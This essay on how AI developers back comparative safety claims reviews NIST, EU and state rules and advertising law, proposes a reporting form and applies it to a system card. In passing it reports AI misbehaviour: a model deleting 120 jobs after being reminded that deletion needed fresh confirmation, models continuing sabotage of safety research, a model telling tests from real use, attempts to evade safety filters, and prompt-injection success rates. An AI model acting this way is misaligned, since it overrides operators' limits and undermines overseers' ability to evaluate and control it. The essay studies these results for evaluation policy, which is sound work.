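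The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) in January 2026, and international guidance still linked to that draft in July. The draft describes its practices as voluntary. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses a practice called "Report Qualified Claims". Both practices would improve comparative claims, but the draft concentrates on what models can do, not on how they behave.

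The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a similar gap. Its best practices for automated testing leave out refusal tests, adversarial tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, which are a large part of what developers mean by "safer".

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report covers "systemic risk identification, analysis and mitigations", according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

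The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a description of how the new model differs from the developer's other models on the market. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a self comparison, but a developer can satisfy it without any test results for an older model. The report also goes to a regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. A developer needs detailed evidence about an older model mainly when it wants the lighter treatment for models similar to a safe reference model.

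California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, along with the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The ban could therefore cover a false claim that a new model is less likely than its predecessor to help with biological weapons, but probably not an inflated claim about flattery.

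Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The amended act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Named baseline? | New run of the old model? | Rival results? | Disclosure of regressions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (voluntary) | Yes, human or other | No | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
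| EU Code model report | Only for the reference-model route | No | No | Only as part of the risk analysis |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

### What advertising law adds

Advertising law covers many claims that these rules don't. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that says tests support its claim must have those tests, and for safety claims the FTC usually expects sound scientific evidence. A competitor can also sue under the federal Lanham Act over false or misleading statements about either company's product.

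American law is more lenient towards vague boasts, known as puffery, than towards specific claims, on the theory that no sensible buyer relies on them. A lawyer could argue that "the world's most aligned model" is puffery, but would find it much harder to say the same of "fails a quarter as often as Claude Fable 5.1". This gives a cautious company a reason to prefer the less informative claim.

European law has rules for advertisements that identify a competitor, by name or by implication. The advertiser must compare products that meet the same needs, and compare them objectively on features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". The UK's advertising code has much the same test. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser must tell people how they can check the comparison. AI developers would find that difficult when the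 test questions are secret.

European law already treats a comparison with a competitor's product differently from a comparison with the advertiser's own older product. The latter doesn't identify a competitor, so only the general rules against misleading advertising apply to it. The advertising rules clearly cover a launch announcement aimed at customers, but it is less clear that a system card counts as advertising.

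American authorities have acted against several companies over claims about AI products. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. According to the FTC, the company's algorithms weren't among the 100 best in NIST's tests. A month earlier, the FTC had brought a case against Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners. Texas had already settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it advertised for software that summarises patients' records.

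All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much evidence the companies needed. None of them is a ruling on whether a developer may call one language model safer than another. But the IntelliVision case shows how useful a common outside test can be, because the FTC could check a claim about the whole market against results that the company didn't control.

### A reporting form

A developer could fill the gaps in these rules with three tables: one comparing the new model with its predecessors, one with its rivals, and one with fixed standards. If a test includes both predecessors and rivals, its results would go into the first two tables as separate rows. Every row would have the fields below. Fields marked "New" go beyond the published standards described above.

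| Field | Reason for it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Property, test and test version | Scores from different versions may not be comparable | New |
| New model: version, date, and whether customers get the same one | An earlier version may behave differently | STREAM |
| Baselines: names, versions and dates | A developer can otherwise pick an easy one | Samadi's audit template; the choice of models is new |
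| Whether the tester ran the baselines again | Old scores may come from an old grader | New |
| Tools, harness, reasoning effort and safeguards for every model | Settings can matter more than the model | STREAM for the new model; new for the baselines |
| Number of items, how the tester chose them, and whose failures they came from | Items that one model failed favour the others | STREAM, except the last part |
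| Grader, and its agreement with people | Graders make mistakes, sometimes more about one model | STREAM |
| Failure rate of every model | A change alone doesn't show how safe the model is | STREAM for the new model; new for the baselines |
| Difference, with a 95% interval | Chance may explain it | STREAM for intervals on scores; new for differences |
| Who wrote, ran and paid for the test | Each of them can have an interest in the result | Partly STREAM |
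| Regressions, all of them in the summary | Most readers see only the summary | New |
| Permitted headline | It ties the claim to the rows that support it | New |

The longer version of the audit template in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) has a field for a "comparator or baseline". Samadi wrote the template for outsiders who review a claim after publication. A developer that filled in this field before publication might notice that its claim and its evidence have different baselines.

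The harness needs its own entry because it can change scores substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same test can vary by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers traced conflicting scores for the same model to different harnesses.

The version of the test also matters. Attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's July card and 4.8% of the time in its September card. The model had the same name in both cards, so the most likely explanation is that the set of attacks changed.

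The self-comparison table should include as baselines the previous release, the model that customers are replacing, the earlier model that scored best on that test and, if the developer keeps one, an anchor model. The peer table should include the strongest current model from each main competitor or give a reason for leaving it out. For a fixed standard, the developer should also state what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it decided this before running the test. STREAM already calls for both.

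"All regressions" needs a definition, or developers will list every random fluctuation. A workable rule is to report any test where the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely on the worse side of zero. Developers should also list any test too small to detect a decline worth worrying about, or they could avoid reporting regressions by running small tests.

The permitted headline depends on what the tables contain.

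- "Safer than model X on this test" needs one row, with an interval that excludes zero.
- "Our safest model on this test" needs the best earlier model among the baselines.
- "Safer than its rivals on this test" needs the rivals' names and versions next to the claim.
- "Safe enough to release" needs a fixed standard and can't rest on the other two tables alone.

### The form filled in for Claude Opus 5

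Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit found the model to be "our most aligned model to date" and the least susceptible to being tricked into misuse. The system card states that Opus 5 "cooperates with misuse less than any other model we tested". The announcement names the audit, which makes its claims better than many launch claims. The table shows how much of the form can be filled in from Anthropic's description of the audit.

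| Field | Entry for the behavioural audit |
|---|---|
| New model | Opus 5, final version |
| Baselines | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Best earlier model included? | **Empty** |
| Baselines run again? | Apparently, with about 3,200 investigations per model |
| Configuration | The model without its fallback to Opus 4.8; varied tools, instructions and effort |
| Items | About 1,600 scenarios, mostly handwritten, each used twice |
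| Whose failures the items came from | **Empty** for scenarios based on real sessions |
| Grader | Mythos 5 |
| Grader's agreement with people | **Empty** |
| Failure rates | Average scores in charts; no figures in the text |
| Difference and interval | 95% intervals for each model's score; **empty** for the difference |
| Who ran it | Anthropic |
| Rivals | None named |

The first empty field matters most. Anthropic had previously rated Claude Mythos Preview as slightly better aligned than Mythos 5, which made it the obvious baseline, but the audit's written findings don't mention it. Opus 5 may well be better aligned than Mythos Preview, but a claim about models "to date" includes Mythos Preview, which isn't one of the three named baselines.

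A customer could also easily take "any other model we tested" to include GPT or Gemini models. Anthropic names only its own models in the audit, so the claim is a self comparison.

Some of the scenarios also continue real sessions in which a model had done something reckless or destructive. If those sessions came from older Claude models, the scenarios would tend to favour Opus 5, as explained earlier for tests built from a predecessor's failures. This possibility makes it harder to judge the announcement's claim that Opus 5 is the "safest model yet" at avoiding reckless actions. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by stating which models produced the sessions.

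Other tests in the card do have figures. All the rates below are failures, so lower is better.

| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, no system prompt | 3.66% | 2.54% | 3.35% | 2.91% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, no system prompt | 0.09% | 0.35% | 0.59% | 0.03% |
| Malicious coding requests not refused | 11.00% | 10.58% | 7.63% | 9.75% |
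| Malicious computer tasks not refused | 6.25% | 18.30% | 15.32% | 14.29% |
| Browser prompt injection, no safeguards, with thinking | 3.70% | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Continued sabotage of safety research (AISI) | 0.1% | 0.8% | – | 13.6% |

Two of the first four rows count against the claim about misuse, because Opus 5 had the highest failure rate of the four models on single harmful requests and on malicious coding requests. The coding result is weak evidence, since the test has only 61 malicious prompts and even the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 amounts to about two of them. The result for single requests is stronger evidence. Opus 5's failure rate was 1.1 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, give or take 0.2 if Anthropic's margins of error are 95% intervals.

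Anthropic attributes the higher rate mainly to replies about illegal substances and disordered eating that sometimes contained too much practical detail. Opus 5 also refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8, so part of the change may be a trade-off. But Anthropic writes only that the model "maintained high harmless response rates" in the executive summary. The form would require the summary to include the fall from 97.46% to 96.34%.

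The summary does disclose that Opus 5 hallucinates slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. According to the key findings of the alignment chapter, Opus 5 also ignores explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5. In one case it deleted 120 jobs after a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the chapter, and revised the chapter in response to its objection that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

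The best evidence for the alignment claim comes from outside the audit. AISI repeated its sabotage test with Opus 5, which continued sabotage already under way in two of 1,482 cases (about 0.1%). Mythos Preview, the missing baseline, did so 1.7% of the time. AISI cautions that Opus 5 could tell AISI's tests from real use 95% of the time when asked to choose between them, so the result may not carry over to real use.

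The configuration also matters. When Opus 5's filters flag a request, Anthropic's own apps pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran a smaller audit of the whole system and found it slightly less aligned on some dimensions than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves worse. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 can do less damage. That view is reasonable, but it means "most aligned" describes Opus 5 alone and "safer" describes the whole system.

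The peer table would have one main row. On the 1,130-attack version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the rivals through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so any bias from this difference would favour the rivals. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable, because the attackers in the original competition had targeted that model.

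In the threshold table, Anthropic would record that Opus 5 doesn't reach the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons and that overall alignment risk is very low. The second finding relies on Anthropic's earlier rating of Fable 5 as very low risk and on the absence of new concerns about Opus 5. If Anthropic had recorded that dependence, readers could have seen in September, when it raised its risk rating for Mythos 5.1, that the rating for Opus 5 might need another look too.

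With these tables, Anthropic could have written the claim like this:

> In our automated behavioural audit, Opus 5 behaved better overall than our earlier models Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and cooperated less with misuse. Without a system prompt, however, it failed on 3.7% of single harmful requests, up from 2.5% for Opus 4.8. It also hallucinates slightly more than Opus 4.8 and ignores explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5. With 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant rival with a comparable result. We did not compare Opus 5's alignment with that of rivals. Opus 5 does not reach our higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

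This is less catchy than "our most aligned model to date", but it would fit in the announcement's section on safety.

### What the form would cost

The most obvious drawback is length, and the Opus 5 card already has more than 190 pages. But the form mostly gathers facts a developer has to know anyway. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Developers could also limit the full form to tests that support a claim in the announcement or the summary, and leave the rest of the card as it is.

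Rerunning older models also costs money, though much less than training a new one. Access to rivals' models is harder to buy, because of the contracts and filters described earlier. A developer that can't test those models can leave the peer table empty and explain why, but it seems fair that it then couldn't make a headline claim about rivals.

A shared form would encourage developers to aim for its tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. The form's fields for dates and new runs would expose outdated scores, but not the trying of several versions. Hidden test questions would help, as would requiring developers to report how many versions they tested before choosing one.

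The form could also penalise the developers that test and disclose most. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant decline. A developer that publishes ten independent tests has a 22% chance of reporting at least one false decline. With 40 tests, the chance rises to 64% (1 − 0.975⁴⁰).

The more open developer would therefore often look worse, as Anthropic did when CAISS reviewed its card. Reporting the number of tests beside the number of regressions would help, because one regression in 40 tests is a better record than none in two. Reviewers can also help. Samadi's scoring system gives little or no credit for anything a developer doesn't report, so a company can't improve its score by withholding results.

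### Developers' own tests or a common outside test?

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that no other high-stakes industry lets companies measure themselves, and that AI shouldn't either. This overstates the contrast, since aircraft makers do much of their own certification testing under a regulator's supervision. But the essay is right that numbers from different companies are rarely comparable.

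Developers can measure some behavior that outside testers can't measure without the developer's records. For example, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million of Opus 5's training episodes and monitored the model's use inside the company. It found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored replies.

Self-driving cars present the same difficulty. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain that US crash reports don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so a company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. An analysis of Waymo's cars could correct for this because it used records of the 7.14 million miles they drove without a human driver. Lin and colleagues conclude that an operator's involvement may be necessary for a good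 comparison, but that it makes open methods and independent replication more important. Counts of AI incidents require the same care, because they depend on how many people use a model and how closely its developer watches for them.

A shared outside test is better for peer comparisons, especially if the tester keeps the items secret from all the developers. NIST began such a programme in August 2026. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it won't settle arguments about safety soon, but the same method would suit tests of refusal or prompt injection.

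It makes sense for developers to fill in the self-comparison table, and for outsiders to check a sample of it and fill in the peer table. Outside testers should use the same form as developers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, proposes disclosure principles for developers, independent researchers and government agencies alike.

AISI's work on Opus 5 comes close to this arrangement. AISI chose the tests, ran five Claude models under the same conditions and had Anthropic print its findings word for word. Adding models from OpenAI and Google to the table would allow a comparison with rivals, but AISI used full access to the Claude models' reasoning and would need the same access from the other companies.
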